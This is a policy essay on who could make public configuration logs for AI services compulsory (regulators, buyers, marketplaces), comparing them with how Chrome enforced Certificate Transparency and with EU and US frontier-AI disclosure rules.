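# Who could enforce configuration logs for AI services

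## What an AI configuration log is and who would have to enforce it

An AI configuration log is a public, append-only record of changes to a deployed AI service. The provider (the company that runs the service) adds a dated entry whenever it replaces the model, rewrites the instructions that steer it, adjusts a safety filter or connects a new tool. Outsiders can detect if an entry is later altered or removed. Such logs are still mostly a proposal. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Logging certificates became nearly universal because browsers rejected those that weren't logged. AI services have no equivalent of the browser, so someone else would have to enforce logging, and it is not obvious who.

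Such a record would be useful because a provider can change much of an AI service without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes into layers. At the model layer, a provider can retrain the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or quantise them, which means storing them at lower precision to reduce computation. At the system layer, it can revise the system prompt (the hidden text that precedes every conversation), the classifiers that block certain answers, and the rules that route questions to different models. At the surface layer, the chat app may behave differently from the programming interface (API) through which other companies build on the same model. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update when it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. They find that current governance frameworks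 focus on the model layer, although many of the changes happen in the system layer.

### One entry and one edit

Suppose a provider runs a chat service called Lark and adds entry 41 to its log on 3 March. Two weeks later an employee inserts a sentence into the system prompt so that the model will recommend a partner company's travel insurance, and the provider adds entry 42.

| | Entry 41 | Entry 42 |
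|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 March, 09:00 | 17 March, 14:20 |
| Model version | lark-2-0211 | lark-2-0211 |
| Hash of the system prompt | 9f2c…71e0 | 47ab…c30d |
| Filter version | 5.3 | 5.3 |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can in practice construct a second document to fit a given string. A reader of entry 42 therefore learns that the prompt changed at 14:20 on 17 March while the model and the filter stayed as they were, but learns nothing about the insurance. The provider has fixed the text without publishing it. Cryptographers call this a commitment: if a court or an auditor later obtains the prompt, anyone holding it can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. (A careful provider mixes a random string into the prompt before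 hashing, since an outsider could otherwise test guesses at a short one.)

A model version is useful in a log only if it names one fixed artifact, and many names in use do not. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the API name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while using it for several successive versions of the model, as Abraham and Bucknall show from its changelog. A log that recorded only that name would have shown no change. Compression raises the same problem. Ferrara, in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reports that quantised models can pass the usual short bias tests and still be measurably more biased when they reach users, and wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration of whatever they test. A log entry would need those details too.

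An edit of this kind caused trouble in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI identified and reversed an unauthorised change to the system prompt (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*). A configuration log would have publicly recorded when the edit was made. But an employee who could get round the company's review could presumably get round its logging too, unless something downstream rejected unlogged prompts.

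### How the log resists tampering

A Merkle tree makes a log append-only in a way that outsiders can check. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, defines each parent as h(left | right), the hash of its two children set side by side. Altering an old entry changes every hash above it, including the top one, so anyone who saved the earlier top hash can detect the change. The log's operator signs the top hash and publishes it as a "checkpoint".

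To prove that entry 42 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the top of the tree. The recipient combines these with the entry, and if the result equals the published top hash, the entry is in the log. The proof takes three hashes in a log of eight entries and grows very slowly as the log does. *Right to History* (2026), citing earlier work by Crosby and Wallach, gives a size of only about 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's. An operator could still try to show one log to journalists and a different one to customers, so users need to compare the checkpoints they receive.

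These measures protect the log, but they don't show that the server runs the logged configuration. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for designers of such systems, warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs." Lark's provider could log the hash of one prompt and run another. Remote attestation reduces this risk. Secure hardware in the server measures the software the server has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the hardware's manufacturer vouches for. A customer's program can compare the signed measurement with the log entry before it sends anything. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer, and the assurance covers only the components that the hardware measures.

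### The claimant model

Engineers who build log software at Google noticed that people planning new logs tended to copy CT's design, including parts that suited only certificates. To correct this, they developed the "claimant model". Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software, defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer relies on the claim to take an action that it would not take if the claim were false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter acts against claimants who make false ones. The table compares the certificate system with Lark.

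| Role | Website certificates | Lark's configuration log |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority, the company that issues certificates | Lark's provider |
| Claim | "I am authorised to certify this key for this domain" | "Since 14:20 on 17 March, Lark has run this model, prompt and filter" |
| Believer | Browser | The software at the user's end |
| Verifier | Domain owner | Someone with access to the server, or a program that reads its attestation |
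| Arbiter | Browser maker | Nobody yet |

A browser cannot tell whether a domain's owner really asked for a certificate. The owner knows, but doesn't see the certificates that other people's browsers accept. If browsers accept only certificates that are in a log, the owner can check the log for every certificate a browser has relied on. This is why, in Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a believer should act on a statement only after verifying that the log includes it. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a set of slides by Blauzvern from Google's open source security team, gives the same rule: "No inclusion means the statement shouldn't be relied upon."

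The mathematics does not make a believer follow that rule. If the user's software connects whether or not a proof arrives, Lark's provider can leave out entry 42, or never open a log, without interrupting its customers' conversations. Publicity does put some pressure on the provider. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* argues that a company which might be coerced into making one false claim to one party will expect to be caught if it has to make every claim in public. That reasoning holds only for claims the company must publish, because otherwise it can stay silent instead of lying.

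Even compulsory publication may not be enough. Hicks cites research on English local government, where replacing formal audits with a requirement to publish datasets weakened accountability, and concludes that transparency needs outside mechanisms that can impose consequences. Someone also has to read the log. The transparency.dev guide compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras when nobody is watching the screens. The footage helps after a theft, but only if someone notices the theft.

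### Why nobody stands where the browser stands

CT could rely on the browser because one set of companies issues certificates and another writes the program that accepts or rejects them. A chat provider usually writes both the app and the server software, so even if the app refused to connect without an inclusion proof, the provider could remove that check in an update. People who use a chat service through a web browser have a program independent of the provider, but it authenticates only the website. Nothing in the connection identifies the model or the prompt behind the page, and the provider also supplies the page's code.

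Businesses that use the API look better placed to enforce logs, because their own software could in principle reject an unlogged service on every request. But they currently have nothing to check. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell API access to their models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts that run models through their own commercial APIs. All nine companies expose versioned model names, five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot, and two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. None publishes information that would let an outsider confirm that the model being served is the one its safety documents describe. A single rater did the scoring, so the finer differences between companies are uncertain, but this last finding is more reliable because the researchers looked for counterexamples.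 *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study of 13 providers, came to the same result. It also found that deployed models' behaviour on repeated test questions could vary with time, language and host, but could not attribute the variation to a cause.

Customers can try to detect changes themselves. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and judged software-only methods fundamentally unreliable. Statistical tests on the output need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, while tests on the model's word probabilities fail because of the ordinary randomness of production systems. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a more modest defence, in which each business keeps a suite of tests for the risks that matter to its own application and opens a review when results fall below a threshold. This can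 reveal that something has gone wrong for that business, but not what the provider changed. Terms of service may also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have clauses that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

Existing technology can let a customer's software check an AI service against a published record. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, describes a product that publishes a commitment to a model's weights, binds the commitment to the server and lets the customer's software check it on each request. In an earlier post, Tinfoil (2025) explained how its verifier compares the code on the server with code pinned in a public log. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and the company says it has seen no other host offer such a strong guarantee. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sketches a similar arrangement for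 safety testing, in which secure hardware runs the tests and publishes the results, and users receive attestations that they are dealing with the audited model.

### Who might insist, and who has argued for it

An enforcer is any party that can make logging compulsory by refusing, excluding or penalising services that do not log. Its leverage depends on how much a provider would lose by being refused, compared with what logging would cost. Regulators could require logging by law and fine or ban services that do not comply. Governments and large companies could write it into their contracts and decline to buy from anyone else. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses rent models from several developers, and model aggregators, which offer many providers' models through one interface, could refuse to list services that do not log. App stores could reject apps that do not log, and device makers could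 have their devices check for logging, as Apple's do for its own AI servers with Private Cloud Compute. If none of these parties acted, providers could still log voluntarily, hoping that customers would reward it.

Nobody appears to have published a sustained argument for or against making public configuration logs compulsory. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) makes the nearest case for refusing unregistered services. It proposes that governments require developers of the largest models to register, and make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban on use would give every customer a reason to ask for proof of registration, roughly as a browser checks a website's certificate. But the registry would be confidential. Developers would disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and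 known capabilities only to the government, and the proposal does not cover later edits to prompts or filters. *AI Model Registries* (2024) likewise proposes that national governments collect information before a model's public deployment.

Proposals closer to a configuration log tend not to name an enforcer. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* would include a published identity hash in each deployed snapshot's model name and have test records made inside secure hardware, but it names nobody who would refuse a snapshot without a hash. *Atlas* (2025) puts signed records of a model's data, weights and configurations into an append-only log that verifiers can consult. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, treat prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, and would record who approved each change.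 Theirs is the fullest account of what an entry might contain, but the organisations that run the systems keep the trail and give auditors access under set permissions.

*Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urges governments to consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts and the documents that set out their models' intended values. It argues that a mandate in any large market would force companies to be transparent everywhere. It relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers, rather than a log or a cryptographic check, to catch a company that publishes one prompt and runs another. Abraham and Bucknall also favour disclosure duties, triggered by a change in capabilities, behaviour or components.

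Neumann and colleagues come closest to an objection. They argue that a system prompt shows what a developer intends, but the same instruction can have different effects across models, tasks and phrasings, so a regulator who certifies the text may certify only an intention. A provider could also write a prompt to please the regulator and shape the model's behaviour by other means. They are criticising the use of prompts as evidence of safety, and they still ask for documentation that includes versions, change logs and the reasons for each change, along with tests that the developer repeats after every update.

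## How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

Logging of website certificates was also unenforced at first. Engineers published the Certificate Transparency (CT) standard in 2013, but companies that issued certificates could ignore the logs without penalty. Google's Chrome browser introduced mild penalties for unlogged certificates in 2015 and severe ones by 2018, and Apple followed within months. By the end of 2018, newly issued certificates without proof of logging no longer worked normally in Chrome or on Apple's devices.

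### What the browser checks

A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key. When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks that the certificate sent by the site's server is in date and vouched for by a certificate authority (CA) the browser trusts. Most trusted CAs can vouch for any website, so one careless or dishonest CA puts every site at risk. In 2011 a widely trusted CA improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept internet users' connections in Iran. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues cite the incident in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* as evidence that the certificate system needed strengthening.

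Under CT, the CA usually submits each certificate to several logs around the time of issue. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to add the certificate. The CA can embed the SCTs in the certificate, which requires no work from the website's owner. Some large hosting companies instead have their servers send the SCTs separately. The browser keeps a list of the logs it recognises and their public keys, so it can check the signatures without contacting any log.

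An SCT is weaker than an inclusion proof because it shows only that a log's operator promised to add the certificate. An operator colluding with an attacker could sign the promise and leave the certificate out. Chrome therefore requires SCTs from several logs. In 2018 it required between two and five, with at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate lasts, from logs run by at least two operators.

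Google also drops logs that don't work properly. In February 2017, a log belonging to the company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of itself after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. An outside researcher's monitoring software caught the discrepancy, and Google disqualified the log from that point on. According to Stark and colleagues, the decision affected an estimated 2,000 certificates or fewer.

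Google does not forbid CAs from issuing unlogged certificates, but under its policy these certificates "will simply fail to validate" in Chrome. According to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update*, Chrome's market share was large enough to make logging effectively mandatory for every website certificate.

### Chrome's three steps

Chrome's engineers extended the requirement to one group of certificates at a time. The table gives the Chrome dates from Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide in the browser's code documentation. It also lists the rules that Apple and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, introduced later.

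| Browser or platform | Certificates covered | Start | Penalty for an unlogged certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Extended-validation certificates | 1 January 2015 | Company name disappears from the address bar, but the page loads |
| Chrome | New certificates from Symantec | 1 June 2016 | Chrome rejects the certificate |
| Chrome | All new certificates from publicly trusted CAs | Issued after 30 April 2018, enforced from late July | Full-page warning, and embedded content fails to load |
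| Apple devices | New certificates from CAs that Apple trusts | Issued after 15 October 2018 | Connection fails |
| Firefox on desktop computers | Certificates from CAs that Mozilla trusts | 4 February 2025 | Connection fails with an error |

Extended-validation certificates were the CAs' premium product. The CA checked the buyer's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name in green beside the address. Netcraft's *Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome* reports that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, charged $995 a year for one, while a basic certificate from another of its brands cost $10.95. Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would stop displaying the name unless the CA had logged the certificate. It exempted existing certificates that were already in a log by listing them in the browser.

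Stark and colleagues found in the logs that most CAs did not begin embedding SCTs in extended-validation certificates until the month before the January 2015 deadline. Several months after the deadline, Netcraft, an internet security company, counted more than 10,000 extended-validation certificates, 5% of the total, that Chrome displayed without the company name. Of these, 58% dated from before the deadline but were missing from the exemption list, in some cases because the CA had not logged them in time and in others because of a bug in Google's code. The effect on browsing was smaller, as the company name was never missing from more than 4% of connections that used extended-validation certificates.

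The mild penalty got the CAs that sold most extended-validation certificates to comply, but not all CAs. Between January 2015 and July 2018, DigiCert left embedded SCTs out of 125 of the 210,322 extended-validation certificates it issued, while Verizon's certificate business left them out of 8,550 of its 8,556. Earlier research had suggested that users may not notice when the company name is missing, so the pressure probably came less from visitors than from the CAs' own advertising, which promised buyers a green bar.

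In 2015 Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the permission of the domains' owners, who included Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google's engineers, using only the CT logs, took a few minutes to find more that Symantec's inquiry had missed. A further audit by Symantec found 164 certificates covering 76 domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Sleevi argued that wider logging might have exposed the missed certificates sooner.

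When Chrome 53 began enforcing this rule around the start of September 2016, it rejected a Chase bank rewards site. Ayer, in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, traces the failure to a Symantec option to hide full domain names from the logs, which Chrome did not accept. United Airlines had chosen the same option for public websites but replaced its certificates before Chrome 53 reached ordinary users. Logging failures caused 1.2% of all certificate errors Chrome displayed in the week ending 9 September, and 0.3% five weeks later.

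In September 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's old certificate system altogether, in phases, even though Symantec's certificates were being logged. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome first dropped certificates issued after 1 December 2017 and then those issued before 1 June 2016. Logging had become compulsory on the second date, so the certificates Chrome trusted longest were ones that Google could find in the logs.

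For the final step, which covered every new certificate, Google engineer Devon O'Brien wrote to all the CAs in a shared industry database. In *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (2018), he told them to test their systems with customers before the end of March. An engineer at the CA GlobalSign replied that some of its SCTs had been invalid because its software sometimes listed a certificate's contents in a different order from the version sent to the logs. GlobalSign had learned of this only from an outside report, and he wondered how many other CAs unknowingly had the same fault. The CAs still had about two months to check. Certificates issued before the cut-off remained valid, and companies could switch off the requirement on devices they managed.

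### Apple and Firefox

Apple's rule reached further than Chrome's because it covered all of macOS and iOS, so apps would also fail to connect to servers with unlogged certificates (DigiCert, *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement*, 2018). In June 2018, *Apple Program Updates* (Spann and Basile, 2018) listed the number of SCTs Apple would require from CAs, from two for the shortest-lived certificates to five for the longest. In 2021 Apple began requiring three SCTs instead of two for certificates that lasted more than about six months. Two days after the change, GlobalSign learned that it was still issuing such certificates with two SCTs and that connections were failing, according to its report *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021).

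Mozilla took much longer to require logging. By 2018 Firefox had an experimental version of the check, but Mozilla had kept it switched off for more than a year because it slowed connections. Some of its developers also doubted that the security gain justified the work. Firefox began enforcing the check in version 135, after trials in two earlier test versions. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told website operators that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should need no changes.

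When asked about a former Mozilla colleague's earlier critique of CT, Keeler did not fundamentally disagree. Much of the critique concerned the complexity of a design that provides fairly weak security in practice. Keeler added that a browser can avoid most of this complexity by treating SCTs as extra signatures on the certificate and leaving others to handle the Merkle tree. Firefox also takes its list of approved logs from Google. Mozilla began requiring logging six and a half years after Chrome. By then, CAs already logged almost all certificates because Chrome required it, so rejecting the rest would break little.

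### How many sites complied, and why

Stark and colleagues measured the rollout using statistics that Chrome sends to Google unless users opt out, more detailed error reports from users who had opted in, and scans of websites by Google's search crawler. They also read 75 threads about logging errors on Chrome's help forum, and two researchers independently labelled each thread. Six of the eight authors worked for Google and a seventh for Cloudflare, which had also invested in CT, so most of them were assessing their own employer's project. They still published figures that reflect badly on Chrome's warnings.

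In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of secure connections in Chrome met its logging rules, although Chrome required logging for only 15%. By the week ending 2 September, a few weeks after the final step took effect, Chrome required logging for 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The failures were about one in 500 of all secure connections, including those that fetched only an image or a script. The two weeks are not fully comparable, because the 15% includes connections whose certificates would have lost only the company name Chrome displayed if they had not been logged.

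Most early compliance had an identifiable cause. Stark and colleagues checked which compliant websites had a certificate that Chrome already required CAs to log, which bought from GlobalSign, and which used Cloudflare, a company that delivers other organisations' websites through its own servers. GlobalSign had begun embedding SCTs in all its certificates in autumn 2017 to prepare for the final deadline. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, although browsers did not require this for most of its customers. The shares below are of compliant sites in three samples: the 10,000 most visited sites, about 1.9 million sites visited by Chrome users, and about 459,000 sites from the HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built.

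| Possible reason for logging | Top 10,000 | Visited by Chrome users | HTTP Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-validation certificate | 13.4% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| Symantec certificate | 26.8% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| GlobalSign certificate | 10.3% | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| Cloudflare | 42.4% | 26.6% | 42.5% |

The categories overlap, and the researchers inferred the reasons for compliance from the certificates without asking anyone. Even so, Chrome's existing and announced rules can account for at most about half of the compliant sites in the top 10,000, and Cloudflare's choice accounts for most of the rest. This is evidence that a company will log without being forced to, but Google had already announced that logging would become compulsory when Cloudflare made that choice. We therefore cannot tell from the February figures how many companies would have logged if no browser had planned to reject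 unlogged certificates.

The timing of growth also suggests that Chrome drove adoption. The share of page loads with at least two valid SCTs rose slowly in 2015, jumped in mid-2016 around the Symantec deadline, levelled off through 2017 and rose again in the months before the final deadline. Stark and colleagues describe these links as likely rather than proven, since they had no comparison group of CAs without a deadline.

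### What enforcement cost Chrome

Google postponed its first deadline for requiring every new certificate to be logged. Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, called October 2017 an "achievable and realistic goal", but six months later Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, moved the date to April 2018. He explained that other browser makers were developing their own support, log operators had concerns to settle, and companies needed controls for managing their own certificates. Google kept to the new date. The delay gave others time to prepare, but it also shows that even the maker of the dominant browser had reasons to wait for the rest of the industry.

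Users often ignored the refusal. In the week ending 2 September 2018, they clicked through 49.0% of Chrome's logging warnings, compared with 28.2% of all bypassable certificate warnings and 4.9% of phishing and malware warnings. The affected sites were often ones people could not easily do without. Of the ten sites that caused the most logging errors that week, eight belonged to governments, and none of the ten supplied any SCTs. Refusal gave much less protection to users who clicked through, but it still put pressure on CAs, since a site that loses half its visitors at a warning page has a strong reason to complain to the CA that sold it the certificate.

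In 19% of the help-forum threads, users noted that the site worked in another browser or said they would use another browser for it. One had downloaded a competitor and was starting to like it. The percentage is a poor guide to how many users left, because people who post on a help forum are hardly typical and many of these threads followed a bug in autumn 2016, when outdated copies of Chrome rejected large numbers of correctly logged sites. But a browser that refuses sites its rivals accept risks losing users over other companies' mistakes as well as its own. In 60% of the threads, people tried or suggested something irrelevant, such as disabling their antivirus software, so most of them could not tell from the warning who was at fault.

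Google was unusually willing to bear these burdens. It had created CT, ran many of the logs and made Chrome. Stark and colleagues doubt that logging would have spread so widely without large sponsors such as Google and Cloudflare.

### Five conditions for effective refusal

The rollout suggests five conditions under which refusal can make logging compulsory. Because they come from a single success, it is impossible to tell which are necessary. Each ends with a question that a candidate enforcer of AI configuration logs would face.

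1. The enforcer can check a proof of logging in milliseconds, at the moment of use. In Chrome 69, checking the SCTs took a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and 99% of checks finished in under 13.3. That speed was possible because the browser had only to verify signatures and never had to wait for a log to reply. Does an AI service supply anything that the candidate could check this cheaply, and does it cover the configuration actually running?

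2. Few parties have work to do. A CA that embedded SCTs brought all its customers into compliance at once, and most website owners never had to know that CT existed. By contrast, a security feature called key pinning, which each site owner had to configure, attracted very few sites, and Google decided to withdraw it from Chrome. How many providers would have to change their systems, and would their customers have to do anything?

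3. Penalties begin small and grow on a published schedule. Chrome started by removing a company name, then refused certificates from one CA that had broken the rules, and only then refused unlogged certificates from everyone. It also left older certificates alone. Each step exposed faults while few users could suffer from them. Can the candidate impose anything milder than exclusion, and can it apply a new rule only to future changes?

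4. The enforcer reaches enough of the market that refusal costs more than logging. Chrome had over two billion installations, and Netcraft estimated in 2015 that up to half of an affected site's visitors might see the lost company name. A CA whose certificates failed for that many people would struggle to sell them, whereas logging mostly meant changing its software once and maintaining it. What share of a provider's business passes through the candidate?

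5. Whoever is refused can quickly get a replacement. Google advised owners of rejected sites to ask their CA for a new certificate, and to consider another CA if theirs did not support logging. One certificate does the same job as another, so the site itself stayed the same. Visitors had no such substitute for a government portal or a bank, which may help to explain why so many clicked through the warning. If the candidate refused an AI service, could the provider fix the problem within days, or could customers switch to another service that does the same work?

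## The case for regulators

An AI provider that sells directly to consumers through its own website and app may not depend on any one buyer or marketplace the way CAs depended on Chrome, but it has to obey the law wherever it has customers. A government can therefore require every provider in a market to start logging on the same date. This would help a provider that is willing to log but fears that rivals would study its entries and publish none of their own. Unlike a browser, a regulator can also demand internal records, question employees and punish false entries.

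The case for regulators has to rest on evidence about related duties. The most relevant are in the European Union and three American states, which already require developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage risk.

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company has its offices, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states hold about 20% of the American population but about 40% of the country's AI market. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

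This supports, up to a point, the AI Futures Project's argument that a mandate in one large market would spread to the others. According to the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company gives up little by extending a practice it already has. But logging every change would be new work for most providers, and some might prefer to run a logged service in one place and an unlogged one elsewhere.

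### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, in which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers these models.

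Under the chapter's Measure 7.1, each signatory writes a Model Report that includes a description of how it intends the model to behave. The signatory must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The signatory must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay.

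One model may run with many system prompts. xAI's prompt for its Grok 4 chat service, for example, tells the model to take a non-partisan view of loaded political questions, but its API prompt does not. Measure 7.1 does not specify which prompts the signatory must provide. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that it means the prompts for all the signatory's own products that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and API, mainly because the AI Office needs them to judge whether the signatory's safety measures are adequate. Even if this reading is wrong, Chan thinks the AI Office could probably request the prompts under Measure 10.1, which covers how a model fits into a provider's products. He does not think the Code generally covers prompts written by other companies that build on the model.

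The rules on updates make the Model Report a poor substitute for a log. A signatory must revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools or a serious incident could have that effect. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the revision before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies have stayed the same or another exception applies. The signatory must send each revision to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

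If these rules applied to the travel-insurance sentence in Lark's system prompt, the provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The sentence would annoy users who found out about it, but it would hardly alter the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Chan reads the Code more strictly. He argues that the prompts the AI Office holds must match those in use, because the Code defines a system prompt as what the model receives before a user's interaction begins. He does not say how quickly a signatory would have to correct a mismatch, and his reading seems hard to reconcile with update rules that apply only to material changes.

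Each updated Model Report must contain a dated changelog with a version number and an explanation of what changed. Because the changelog covers the report rather than the service, several edits to the service between two reports could appear as one revision or not at all. The public sees even less, since signatories publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

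Chan suggests that the AI Office could check submitted prompts by asking signatories whether the prompts are up to date, comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the running service, and requesting documents on how the company prevents unauthorised edits. He acknowledges that extracted prompts can be unreliable, and the other two methods depend on the provider's own account. A public log of hashes would give the AI Office a better check, because the office already receives the text and could compare it with the latest entry. A match would show that the provider had given the regulator the same prompt it had logged publicly, though not that the service was running that prompt.

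Most large Western developers accepted the Code. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign. According to Commission guidelines cited by Chan, they are expected to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with those in an approved code.

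According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not request information, demand access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. The AI Act also lets it restrict a model's availability and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would be more drastic than Chrome's refusal, because users could not click through it. But the Commission can use these powers only against breaches of the Act, and leaving a change out of a public log is not a breach.

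The AI Office may also lack the staff to read such a log. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement published with the final text in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

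### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They require a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

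In California and New York, the report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as mass deaths from a weapon the model helped to build. Neither state asks for the system prompt, the filter settings or anything that identifies the exact version of the model. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes a similar report under the Illinois law.

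The developer largely decides when a modification is substantial. California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, both require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. A company that broke its own published rule could face a penalty. But nothing requires the rule to cover prompts or filters, and both statutes define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Changing a prompt uses no training compute, so a developer could plausibly argue that the model had not changed.

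| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What prompts a new disclosure | A change that undermines the case for the model's safety, or six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A new or substantially modified model | The same | The same |
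| System prompt | Goes to the AI Office | Not required | Not required | Not among the contents Hunton lists |
| Annual audit of compliance by outsiders | No, though outside experts test some models | No | No | Yes |
| Public append-only log | No | No | No | No |

Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. From 2028, large developers there must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the full audit reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and the public will see redacted summaries. New York's final statute requires no audits, although WTOP News reports that it requires one when a company first becomes large enough to qualify. Lawmakers removed that requirement from an earlier version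 of the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315's audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some force against an audit of how well a company manages catastrophic risk, but much less against an audit of a log. An auditor could pick thirty dates at random, ask for the company's internal deployment records for each, and check that every change had a matching public entry.

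The RAISE Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to refuse. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when any of this changes materially. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid contribution to the regulator's costs and whatever other liability applies. New York also places no duty on customers, whereas Hadfield and her colleagues wanted to make it unlawful to use an unregistered model.

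New York could move towards a log without passing another statute. The RAISE Act allows the office that administers it, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, to consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. For example, the office could require developers to publish dated hashes of their models and safety filters. It would have to show that the requirement served the Act's purpose of managing catastrophic risk. That purpose might justify logging the filter that blocks questions about weapons, but it would be a weak basis for logging Lark's travel insurance.

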